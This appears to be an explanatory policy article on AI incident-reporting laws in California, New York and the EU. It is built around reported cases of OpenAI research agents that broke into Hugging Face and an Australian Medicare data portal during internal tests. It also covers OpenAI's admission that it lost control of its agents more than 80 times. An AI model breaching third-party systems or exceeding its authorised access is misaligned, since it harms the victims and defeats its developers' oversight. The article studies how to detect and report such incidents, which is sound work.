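California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is not in itself reportable unless it causes death or injury. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out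 over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's proposal would require developers to monitor training and evaluations for conduct that breaches third parties. Such monitoring would help a developer discover incidents, but the state would also need to lower the threshold for reporting them.

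### Do EU rules cover an unreleased model?

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's reporting duty probably does not cover this model, because the duty applies only to models that a developer has placed on the market.

The doubt seems well founded. The AI Act also generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But The Next Web cites no decision by the AI Office, so this is only one outlet's reading of the law.

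It is less clear whether the duty covers the smaller part that GPT-5.6 Sol played in the attack. It might if OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market. OpenAI could argue that it ran Sol in an internal test with its filters switched off, so the incident didn't involve the product it sold. However, the duty concerns the model, and switching off a filter doesn't obviously create a different model.

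The breach would probably also be severe enough to count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. A signatory would then have five days to report it. But a report limited to Sol would leave out most of what happened.

If The Next Web's reading is correct, the EU's reporting rules have a large gap, because developers often test unreleased models with safeguards switched off. The AI Office might learn of an incident later, when the developer submits a risk report on a related model, but that would be too late to help the victim.

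### The Medicare portal

On 23 November 2026, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal. Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from these documents.

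OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

| Date in 2026, Australian Eastern Standard Time | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
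| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
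| 6 October | 109 | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee |

The prime minister dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The two dates are consistent because it was still 18 June in UTC when the agent entered the portal.

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs, and then waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia. At the October hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected parties much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to give notice with partial information.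 He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

The breach probably wouldn't have met the definitions in the American laws, and the EU's rules may not cover an internal agent. If any of the deadlines in those laws or the EU code had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach much earlier. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the EU code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August.

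None of these deadlines would have shortened the first 54 days, because they all start when the developer learns of the incident. They also slightly favour careless developers, since a company that doesn't examine its agents' runs has less to report. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to track and document relevant information before an incident occurs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the evidence may otherwise be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident.

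Services Australia and the government lost time too. OpenAI sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The email was about a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like an ordinary tip, although it also disclosed that a model had accessed files. The news then didn't reach the prime minister's office until about 19 September. A developer that reports a break-in should also phone someone with the authority to respond, and confirm that they understand what happened.

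### Early notice on thin evidence

OpenAI had some reason to wait. By September, it could tell Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records. If an August warning without this information had become public, many patients might have worried unnecessarily. A developer that sent warnings based on flags alone would cause much more needless alarm, since most flags for rare misbehaviour are false.

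A developer doesn't have to warn people about every flag, but it can tell a victim as soon as it confirms that an agent entered the victim's system, before it finishes investigating. At that point, the main uncertainty is usually how much the agent did there. The victim may be better able to find out because it has its own logs, but it needs to know before it deletes them. An early warning also lets the victim repair the weakness. Services Australia confirmed in September that the portal was vulnerable, so another attacker might have used the same weakness during the 29 days that OpenAI waited.

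Anthropic gave notice much faster in July, four days after it began searching for its incidents. It later withdrew part of its explanation of the models' behaviour, but it was right not to wait for a correct account of their reasoning, because the affected organisations could secure their systems without one.

Reporting in stages lets a developer give early notice and correct it later. Under the EU code, signatories follow their first report with updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to Future of Life Institute (2025). If OpenAI had followed this schedule for the Medicare breach and filed its first report on 17 August, its first update would have been due on 14 September, four days after it actually sent its first email.

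In California, an initial report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the developer learns more, it may amend the report but doesn't have to, so an early mistake could remain uncorrected. Both American states exempt incident reports from public disclosure, which makes it easier to report an incident before anyone has fixed the weakness behind it.

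Staged reporting also has weaknesses. A developer could meet the first deadline with a report too vague for anyone to act on, or delay the final report by treating the incident as unresolved. It could also decide too soon that an incident is over, as OpenAI did when it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Regulators could reduce these problems by specifying what the first report must contain and setting a latest date for the final one.

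Under the disclosure framework OpenAI announced in September, the company aims to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. An open timetable may be reasonable for publishing a full account, but OpenAI could set a separate, much shorter deadline for warning the third party.

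Anthropic's internal rules on reporting incidents are less clear. Representative Casar complained in September that the company had not fully answered his question about when staff must escalate incidents to leadership and report them to affected parties and the government.

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. Many of those it finds are likely to be months old, so the affected organisations may already have deleted their logs. In that case, OpenAI's records could be the best remaining evidence of what the agent did.

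Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require developers to publish records showing what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Publishing these records immediately could help other attackers. A developer could instead share the relevant part with the victim in confidence when it first warns them. The warning could also include the time of the break-in, the systems and credentials involved, and the name of someone who can answer questions.
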